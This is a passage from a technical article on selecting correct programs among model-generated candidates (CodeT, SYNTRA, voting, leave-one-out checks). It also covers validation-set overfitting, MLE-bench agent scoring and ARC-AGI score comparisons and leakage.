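| CodeContests, with added tests | 203.7 | 4% |

These false-positive shares describe the tests used for grading, not AlphaCode's final choices. The 4% is only two programs out of 50, and it leaves out programs that were correct but too slow, which bring the total to 46%. The researchers added tests by altering existing inputs and keeping those on which 30 known correct programs gave the same output. A solver can't use this method on a new problem because it has no programs known to be correct.

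*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that searches for inputs that separate programs instead of guessing such inputs. It uses a tool that treats the input as an unknown and looks for a value on which two programs return different outputs. On one problem, all ten programs passed the public tests, but the tool found that the first two returned 0 and 1 on the list [0,0,−1]. The method ended with four groups of programs, and the largest contained seven, all correct.

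With ten programs per problem and seven models, this method raised average accuracy from 75.4% for a single program to 82.6% on HumanEval+, and from 56.5% to 64.7% on LiveCodeBench. Much of the gain came from first removing programs that failed the public examples. Without that step, accuracy fell by about four points on each benchmark, and the largest group was mostly wrong in about twice as many cases.

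### CodeT

CodeT asks the language model to write tests as well as programs. Each test consists of an input and the output that the model expects. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, group the programs that pass exactly the same tests and score each group by

number of programs × number of tests passed.

CodeT illustrates its scoring with the task of squaring a number. One group has two programs that pass three tests, for a score of 6. Another has one program that passes four tests, for a score of 4, so CodeT chooses the first group. In practice, CodeT uses the square root of the number of programs, on the view that passing more tests is better evidence than having more programs in the group.

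Scoring each group of programs by both its size and the number of tests it passes can make up for a mistake in the tests. One HumanEval problem is to check whether every number in a list is below a threshold. A group of 30 programs wrongly accepted numbers equal to the threshold and passed 226 of the tests the model wrote. The group of correct programs passed only 218 but ranked higher because it had 61 programs.

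CodeT assumes that the model's programs and tests are independent samples and that two wrong programs rarely agree by chance. The first assumption is doubtful when the model misunderstands the task, because it can make the same mistake in both programs and tests. One unclearly worded problem asked for the sum of the first and last values in a list, and CodeT's top-ranked programs added up the whole list. On 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems, an early OpenAI model, code-cushman-001, had written a correct program but CodeT ranked another group of programs first. Chen and colleagues attribute most of these errors to the model misunderstanding the problem description.

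On HumanEval without its example tests, CodeT still raised the accuracy of a stronger model, code-davinci-002, from 47.0% to 65.8%, while grouping in AlphaCode's style reached 55.1%. The expected outputs therefore added information beyond the programs' agreement, but they can also lead to worse choices. When Chen and colleagues ranked code-cushman-001's groups by tests alone, accuracy was 29.9%, below the 33.5% for a single program without any selection.

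A solver with training examples should get smaller gains than these, because it can already remove programs that fail the examples. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving the model one example per problem. The table shows the share of problems solved with one submission.

| Selection | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 6.4% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
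| CodeT | 47.3% | 14.3% | 6.2% | 3.2% |
| Remove programs that fail the example | 43.6% | 13.3% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
| Remove them, then use CodeT | 49.6% | 16.1% | 7.9% | 9.6% |

On the introductory problems, CodeT added six points after programs that failed the example were removed. It added nothing on CodeContests, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model writing poor tests for hard problems. *Consistency Meets Verification*, a 2026 paper, addresses this weakness with CodeT's rule, using the agreement between programs and tests to discard bad tests.

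### SYNTRA

SYNTRA, the method proposed by Lee and colleagues, asks a language model to judge the programs' outputs on the test inputs rather than their code. The model sees the training examples, one test input and the different outputs that the passing programs give for it, and picks the most plausible output. SYNTRA then eliminates every program that gives another output, and repeats the process until all the remaining programs agree on every test input.

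Each question costs a model call, so SYNTRA tries to ask as few as possible. For each test input, it assumes that the model will pick the output with the most programs behind it, since that answer would eliminate the fewest. It then chooses the input for which this worst case eliminates the most programs. If V is the number of remaining programs, counted once for each distinct set of outputs, and nᵢ is the size of the largest group that agrees on test input i, SYNTRA chooses the input with the largest value of

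V − nᵢ.

If several inputs tie, the method chooses the one with the shortest outputs. The table shows the method applied to four programs that pass the list task's training pairs, with three test inputs.

| Program | [2,3,1] | [5,2] | [1,2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort from low to high | [1,2,3] | [2,5] | [1,2] |
| Reverse the list | [1,3,2] | [2,5] | [2,1] |
| Sort only if the first number is the largest | [2,3,1] | [2,5] | [1,2] |
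| Count up from the smallest number to the largest | [1,2,3] | [2,3,4,5] | [1,2] |
| **Programs eliminated in the worst case** | 2 | 1 | 1 |

SYNTRA first queries the model on the input [2,3,1]. If the model picks [1,2,3] as the output, only the sorting and counting-up programs remain. They differ only on [5,2], so SYNTRA queries the model on that input next. If the model picks [2,5], only the sorting program remains. When every answer eliminates at least a fixed proportion of the remaining programs, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of the number of programs.

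Lee and colleagues tested the method on three main collections of tasks: Playgol (text editing), MBPP+ (Python problems with a written description) and 1D-ARC (one-dimensional ARC tasks). Each task had one training example. They kept only tasks where at least one passing program was correct and at least one was incorrect. The table shows the share of tasks on which every test output was right.

| Method | Playgol | MBPP+ | 1D-ARC |
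|---|---|---|---|
| Random passing program | 66.6% | 70.6% | 24.0% |
| GPT-4.1 predicts every output directly | 85.7% | 59.7% | 41.9% |
| SYNTRA, with GPT-4.1 choosing outputs | 93.3% | 85.9% | 71.8% |

SYNTRA beat both alternatives on all three collections. It needed 164 calls to GPT-4.1 for the 149 MBPP+ tasks, compared with 1,490 for direct prediction, although SYNTRA also had to generate the programs. The rule for selecting inputs mainly reduces the number of calls, since choosing inputs at random gave similar accuracy with somewhat more calls.

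In a separate test on two small grid-world games, the programs had to predict the result of each move. SYNTRA raised their accuracy from 57.1% to 68.8% in one game and from 62.9% to 67.6% in the other.

Lee and colleagues also compared SYNTRA with majority voting on the full collections, which include tasks with no correct program:

| Method | Playgol | MBPP+ | 1D-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passing program | 76.9% | 56.9% | 25.0% |
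| Majority vote | 77.5% | 55.7% | 28.9% |
| SYNTRA | 82.5% | 59.1% | 38.9% |

Voting hardly helped on the first two collections. SYNTRA improved on it everywhere, but by much less than the filtered results might suggest.

SYNTRA assumes that at least one candidate is correct on all the test inputs. The filtered tasks satisfy this by design. On other tasks, SYNTRA has no way to reject every program, so it eliminates wrong programs until one is left and submits that one. If the model answers with an output that none of the programs produced, SYNTRA replaces it with the most similar output that one of them did produce, although such an answer could be a useful warning that all the programs are wrong. SYNTRA could not have solved the many ARC tasks for which SOAR's models found no correct candidate.

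A single wrong answer can also eliminate the correct program permanently. If each answer is right 95% of the time and a task needs three answers, the correct program remains about 86% of the time.

### Whether the second check makes the same mistakes

A second check is more useful when it fails on different tasks from the first. Suppose voting is right on 70 tasks out of 100 and a model that predicts outputs is right on 80. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on only 6 tasks, so submitting one answer from each solves 94. If the predictor fails only on tasks where voting also fails, submitting both answers solves 80, the same as using the predictor alone.

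SYNTRA's errors seem at least partly separate from the programs' errors, even when the same model writes the programs and chooses the outputs. With Claude Sonnet 4 in both roles, accuracy on the full Playgol collection rose from 82.8% to 89.8%, and with DeepSeek-V3 it rose from 80.0% to 90.2%. In one task, the training example paired a line about a conference in Leuven with the output "Belgium". For a conference in "Corvallis, OR, USA", some programs returned "OR". GPT-4.1 chose "USA", presumably because it recognised the country, knowledge those programs did not use.

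The choice of model matters more when the outputs require calculation. On the filtered MBPP+ tasks, using GPT-4o-mini both to write the programs and to choose the outputs gave 73.2%, little better than a random pick. Using GPT-4.1 to choose the outputs gave 85.9% with the same programs. Another way to get different kinds of error is to combine votes from running code with votes from a language model that works through pseudocode itself, as *DuET* (2026) does. A bug in the code need not affect the model's own working, but both can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task.

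A second model cannot recover information missing from the examples. In another Playgol task, the single training example had the input "worCiqshrbrgrplzaaBirqvwic" and the output "wor". The intended rule was to keep everything before the first capital letter, but keeping the first three letters also fits. For a test input that began "htvpAsgr", the model chose "htv", but the right answer was "htvp". Lee and colleagues suggest asking the user in such cases.

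### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two groups tie on votes, a solver can prefer the one with the shorter program. This works well against hard-coded programs, because a lookup table for three full-sized ARC grids has to store 2,700 output cells, while a general rule may need only a few lines. It also favors programs without unnecessary conditions. In task 1ae2feb7, code that accepts any dividing line can be shorter than code that also checks whether the line is red.

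Choosing the shortest program, unlike voting, does not depend on how often the model writes a rule. CompressARC, which ARC Prize describes, provides some evidence that simplicity is informative without a language model. It trains a 76,000-parameter network from scratch on each puzzle and looks for the shortest description of that puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, though the network's design may also have contributed.

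Other solvers use simplicity more cautiously. Imbue gives it 3% of a program's score. When SOAR selects programs to train its model on, it prefers shorter ones if their training scores are equal. Pourcel and colleagues did this to keep the trained model fast, not because they expected shorter programs to be right more often.

Simplicity is a poor guide when both rules are short. In the "wor" task, taking the first three letters is simpler than finding the first capital, but it is wrong. In the list task, a preference for shorter code would favour reversing over sorting. Code length also depends on the programming language. Python has a built-in sorting function, but in a language without one, the same rule would take many more lines.

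## Testing on data the search never saw

When a model writes a program with all the training pairs in its prompt, passing those pairs is weak evidence, because the model may have fitted the program to them. A solver can get better evidence by hiding one pair from the model and testing on it afterwards. *Leave-one-out checking* does this with each pair in turn:

```
function leave_one_out(training_pairs, budget):
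    for each hidden in training_pairs:
        rest = training_pairs without hidden
        programs = sample budget programs with only rest in the prompt
        passing = programs that solve every pair in rest
        record the share of passing that also solve hidden
```

If the solver hides [5,4] → [4,5] in the list task, a lookup table made from the other two pairs fails because it has no answer for [5,4]. But sorting and reversing both still pass, because the hidden list is in descending order like the others. All three training inputs of task 1ae2feb7 contain a red line, so a program that searches for red passes whichever pair the solver hides. Leave-one-out checking can catch programs that store or patch individual pairs, but it misses any assumption that holds in every pair.

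### The cost of hiding one pair out of three

Hiding one of three training pairs removes a third of the model's evidence. Suppose a task turns blue shapes to the left, turns green shapes to the right and flips red ones, and each training pair shows one colour. Nobody can work out the whole rule from two of these pairs, so every program would probably fail on the hidden one, even if the model could have solved the task with all three.

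The check also needs three sets of programs instead of one. If the solver then puts all three pairs back in the prompt and samples again, it gets new programs that it has not tested on a hidden pair.

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra examples can help. Its 1,600 ARC-style tasks each come from a program that can produce any number of pairs. A small neural network trained from scratch on three pairs per task got 17.6% of the test inputs right, and with 24 pairs per task it got 77.4% right. The experiment does not show the effect of dropping from three pairs to two, and a language model that has already learned many common rules may depend less on the number of examples.

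Solving one hidden pair also proves little. It shows, with 95% confidence, only that a program is wrong on less than 95% of inputs. How much it should increase trust in the program depends on how often wrong programs also solve that pair. Suppose half the programs that solve the two visible pairs are right. If 10% of the wrong ones also solve the hidden pair, 91% of the programs that solve all three pairs are right. If 80% of the wrong ones solve it, because the three pairs are much alike, that share falls to 56%.

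Mondorf and colleagues gave each task ten test inputs, so we can work out how often a model that gets one input right also gets the others right. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of all test inputs right. It got at least one of the ten inputs right on 93.2% of tasks, but all ten on only 23.2%. So if the model gets a randomly chosen test input right, the chance that it also gets the task's other nine right is 23.2/63.5, or about 37%.

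A program should be more consistent than this. The models wrote the output grids directly, so some failures were presumably mistakes in filling in a grid. Faulty tasks are a less likely explanation, because the researchers reviewed every task by hand, and on 68.9% of tasks each of the ten inputs was solved by at least one model.

Leave-one-out checking is more useful for comparing two versions of a solver than for judging one program. Without using any test answers, a developer can hide one pair in each of 400 tasks and count how many hidden pairs each version solves. If a version's accuracy is near 50%, its standard error is 2.5 percentage points.

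### When a validation set stops being held out

Tasks with hundreds of examples have enough for a separate validation set. LLM-PV, for instance, keeps half of its examples for validation and never shows the model the results. If a solver shows the model the validation scores and asks for a better program, the validation set gradually becomes training data.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* why reusing held-out data can make scores misleading. A program's score on held-out data is a fair estimate of its performance on new data as long as the program does not depend on the held-out data. If someone writes 1,000 programs before testing any of them, correcting for the number of programs is enough, as in the finite-class bound. That correction fails once the result of one test influences which program is written next.

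Scores can reveal a validation set's answers even when nobody has looked at the answers themselves. Suppose the set has 100 yes/no questions and 400 programs answer them at random. About 184 of the programs will score above 50%, with an average of about 54%. A new program that takes a majority vote among those 184 will get about 88% of the validation questions right, but still only half of any new questions.

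The possible damage depends on how much information the feedback contains. If all of it fits into k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ different sequences of feedback. Once the model's random choices are fixed, the search can therefore end in at most 2ᵏ different programs. Dwork and colleagues use this argument for data analysis in general. For a final program that gets all m validation examples right, it gives the finite-class bound with N = 2ᵏ:

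e = (k × ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

With 100 validation examples, ten rounds of feedback and d = 0.05, k is 10 if each round reveals only whether the new program beat the previous best, and the program is wrong on at most 9.9% of inputs. If each round instead reveals how many of the 100 examples the program got right, there are 101 possible answers per round, so k is about 67 and the bound rises to 49%.

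Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, a method that limits what the analyst learns. It compares a program's average score on the training data with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, it reports only that they are. Otherwise it returns a figure with random noise added. The number of questions it can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided the analyst does not overfit too often. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a similar idea for competitions, which is to publish a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Neither method helps much with three training pairs, because the guarantees need a large held-out set.

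### Validation and test scores on MLE-bench

MLE-bench consists of 75 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. An agent gets labelled data and writes programs that train a model to predict the labels of new data. It earns a medal if its predictions on hidden test data would have ranked high enough in the original competition.

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied 22 of these competitions. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor, and most experiments used the model DeepSeek-R1. The agents scored their programs by five-fold validation. They divided the labelled data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, repeated this until each part had been the test set once, and averaged the five results. Each agent then submitted the program with the highest validation score.

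One of the agents, AIDE, nearly always works on the best program it has found so far. Its medal rate kept rising throughout the 24 hours when judged by its own validation scores, but its actual medal rate levelled off and even fell slightly.

To measure how much this mismatch hurt performance, Toledo and colleagues let the agents use the test scores for both the search and the final choice. The medal rate rose by 9.4 percentage points for an agent that used tree search and 12.4 for one that used evolutionary search. It rose by 15 and 16.6 points for two agents that always revised the best program.

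Most of the loss came from the final choice of program. When the agents searched with validation scores as usual and used test scores only to pick the program to submit, the medal rate rose by 9 to 13 points. This closed the whole gap for tree search and evolutionary search, and more than 60% of it for the other two. The agents had often written a better program than the one they submitted. However, the program with the best test score may also have been lucky on the test data, so even a good selection rule would probably gain less than this.

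In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), including several researchers from the earlier study, suspected that noisy scoring had caused the decline. In the earlier set-up, agents could split the data differently for each program and reported their own scores. A lucky split could make a poor program look good, and a bug in the scoring code could give a program a perfect score.

Their new system splits the labelled data once. Agents train on 80%, a separate process scores every program on a hidden 10% during the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final program. They tested the system on 30 competitions with three runs each, using Gemini 3.0 Pro and eight graphics processors. The table shows the average percentile among the human competitors, where higher is better.

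| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents split the data and report their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden data and a separate scoring process | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

After the first day, the agents continued to improve with hidden scoring but made no progress with self-reported scores. The difference between the two scoring methods is 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours in the paper's table, but 13.0 and 18.4 in its text.

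Hambardzumyan and colleagues then checked whether the agents had overfitted to the 10% of the data used during the search. If they had, choosing the final program by its score on that data should have worked much worse than choosing it by its score on the untouched 10%. The difference was marginal, and test results kept improving with either choice. The researchers concluded that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation of the data, had caused the earlier decline.

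That conclusion fits the results, but the new system made three changes at once: it fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents. The experiment therefore can't show which change mattered most. Noise alone also causes a kind of overfitting, because the program with the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. A tenth of a Kaggle data set can contain thousands of examples, so the result is weak evidence about a search that gets feedback on three ARC pairs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

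*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) starts from the same puzzle. An agent that queries one validation set many times could have a large gap between its validation and true scores, yet in ordinary machine-learning research the gap stays small. The title suggests an explanation close to the argument about bits, which is that a result with a short description can contain few details of the validation set.

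Longer searches can still improve results. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports medals in 76.0% of all 75 MLE-bench competitions with 48 hours per task, 13.3 percentage points more than the agent MARS+. Like the official MLE-bench leaderboard, its comparison leaves out submissions that used feedback from the test set.

### Public and hidden ARC tasks

Developers can make the same mistake with whole tasks. Suppose 20 versions of a solver all have a true accuracy of 50%. On 120 tasks, each version's score varies by luck with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, and the best of the 20 scores about 58.5% on average. The effect is usually smaller in practice because versions of the same solver tend to solve the same tasks. But a developer who reports the best version's score on the tasks used to choose it will still overstate its accuracy.

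One precaution is to keep the tasks used for design separate from the tasks used for the final score. In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, Greenblatt adjusted his prompts mostly on public training tasks and a little on 100 public evaluation tasks. He measured the 50% score on a different set of public evaluation tasks. This kept him from inflating the score by fitting his prompts to the scored tasks, but the score could still have benefited from anything GPT-4o had learned about the public tasks in training.

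Hidden tasks offer more protection. The table compares scores on public evaluation tasks with scores on semi-private or private ones.

| System | Benchmark | Public evaluation tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's system | ARC-AGI-1 | 42% | 43% (semi-private) |
| 2020 competition winner | ARC-AGI-1 | 39% | 17% (semi-private) |
| GPT-4o, direct prediction | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 5% (semi-private) |
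| Best private-set system before Greenblatt's post, three answers | ARC-AGI-1 | 54% | 37% (private) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | ARC-AGI-2 | 28.2% | 37.6% (semi-private) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | ARC-AGI-2 | 88.1% | 77.1% (probably semi-private) |

The figures for the older private-set system come from a comment on Greenblatt's post. For Claude Opus 4.5, the public score comes from Symbolica and the semi-private score from ARC Prize. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the public score comes from Imbue and the semi-private score from LLM Stats' *ARC-AGI v2*, a page that collects results from many models.

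A lower score on hidden tasks does not prove overfitting, because the hidden tasks may be harder. The comment that gives the older private-set system's scores also quotes Chollet's description of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks as "more unique and more diverse" than the public evaluation tasks. Greenblatt's system did equally well on public and semi-private tasks, so a general difference in difficulty probably does not explain why the 2020 winner lost more than half its score. Difficulty could still explain part of the loss if the semi-private tasks were especially hard for brute-force search.

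The two newer comparisons are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the hidden tasks, but that run cost $2.20 per task compared with $1.37, so the model probably had a larger reasoning budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-point difference is a little over twice its standard error if both sets have 120 tasks, so it is probably not just luck, though the settings may have differed here too.

Imbue warns against directly comparing public and semi-private scores. It had submitted its solver for semi-private testing, but ARC Prize had paused new community submissions, so Imbue has no semi-private score to compare with its public score of 95.1%.

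### Current scores

The table lists some of the highest recent scores by type of task.

| Tasks | Score | System | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, private | 91.25% | Best competition entry | December 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2, public evaluation | 97.9% | Confluence Lab | February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, public games | 100% | Tycho | July 2026 |

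The most impressive score is the one Faisal reports on the private tasks. Thirteen months earlier, the best entry in the 2025 competition had scored 24%. Chollet and colleagues describe the private tasks as theoretically free from leakage, whereas the semi-private tasks carry some risk of it because ARC Prize has sent them to commercial models. LLM Stats listed GPT-5.5 at 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2 in June 2026, about level with Gemini 3 Deep Think.

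Several systems score at least 99% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists Tycho at 100% for $2,986, Retrodict at 99.9% for $654 and baseline1 at 99.0% for $400. Tycho and baseline1 both write each game's rules as a program and test it, as Zeng and colleagues' system does. Developers can study the public games while they build their systems, so these scores do not show how well the systems would do on hidden games.

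According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two people solved each task, or at least one test input of a task that has several. It is not any one person's score. On ARC-AGI-1, by contrast, the 97% and 98% were the scores of two individuals on the private tasks.

### Familiarity with the benchmark

In December 2025 ARC Prize cited Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC's colour names as evidence that leading models are familiar with the benchmark, but could not tell how much this raised their scores. The colour names don't show whether familiarity helped the model solve tasks. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct test by replacing the digits in the public evaluation tasks with symbols, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for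 1, and leaving everything else unchanged. GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower with symbols on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in each of two runs.

Beger and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual digits. Models may instead read grids of digits better than grids of punctuation marks because they have seen so many tables of numbers. Swapping the digits among themselves, for example changing every 3 to a 7, would help separate the two explanations.

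New tasks provide another kind of evidence. Mondorf and colleagues tested eight language models, which averaged 54.4% on ConceptARC, a collection of simple ARC-style tasks public since 2023, and 31.2% on new tasks modelled on it. Familiarity with ConceptARC may explain part of the difference, but the new tasks may also be harder. In the new counting tasks, for example, the solver often has to draw the count over the original grid instead of as a separate bar.

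### Right answers from unintended rules

A solver can answer even a hidden test input correctly without finding the intended rule. Beger and colleagues asked three models to state a rule in words along with each output grid for the 480 test inputs of ConceptARC. They then judged whether each rule matched the designers' intention, fitted the examples in some other way, or did not fit them.

In one task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude Sonnet 4 instead found the least frequent colours, sorted them by code number and returned the second smallest. This rule fitted all the examples and gave the right test output. In another task, the solver should remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. That rule also fitted the examples, but it gave the wrong test output.

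The first of these would count as a success, like the list program that counts up from the smallest number to the largest. Only the second would count as a false positive.

The table shows how often a correct output came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The models received the grids as text and could run Python code.

| Solver | Share of correct outputs |
|---|---|
| o3 | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 27% |
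| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 19% |
| People | about 7% |

With these settings, o3 got 75.6% of the outputs right, so on roughly a fifth of all test inputs it gave the right answer using a rule the designers had not intended.

The comparison with people is uneven because people saw coloured images, which gave them no reason to sort by code number, and because about 19% of their rules for correct outputs were missing or too unclear to judge. A model's stated rule may also differ from what the model did, although the rules matched the output grids in over 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. A program avoids this problem because its code is the rule that produced the answer.

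More test inputs per task would expose many of these rules. The rule about the least frequent colours would fail on any input where the middle colour was common.

### What to report with a score

A single accuracy figure leaves out most of the information a reader needs to interpret it. The table lists that information, with invented figures for a solver tested on 100 tasks. The solver submits one answer per task, or none if no program passes.

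| Information | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training pass rate | Share of tasks with at least one passing program | 70% |
| Test accuracy | Share of tasks with a correct submitted answer, with its standard error | 55%, plus or minus 5 |
| False-positive share | Share of passing programs that are wrong, both over all programs and averaged over tasks | 12% and 24% |
| Oracle accuracy | Share of tasks with at least one correct candidate | 62% |
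| Budget | Programs and revisions per task, and their cost | 1,000 programs, no revisions, $2 |
| Answers allowed | Number of answers per test input | One |
| Data that guided the design | Tasks used to choose prompts, settings and selection rules | Public training tasks only |

These figures imply that the solver had no correct candidate on 38 tasks and failed to choose a correct one on another seven. It gave a wrong answer on 15 tasks and no answer on 30. About one in five of the answers it submitted was therefore wrong, which someone planning to use the solver would want to know and could not work out from the 55% alone.
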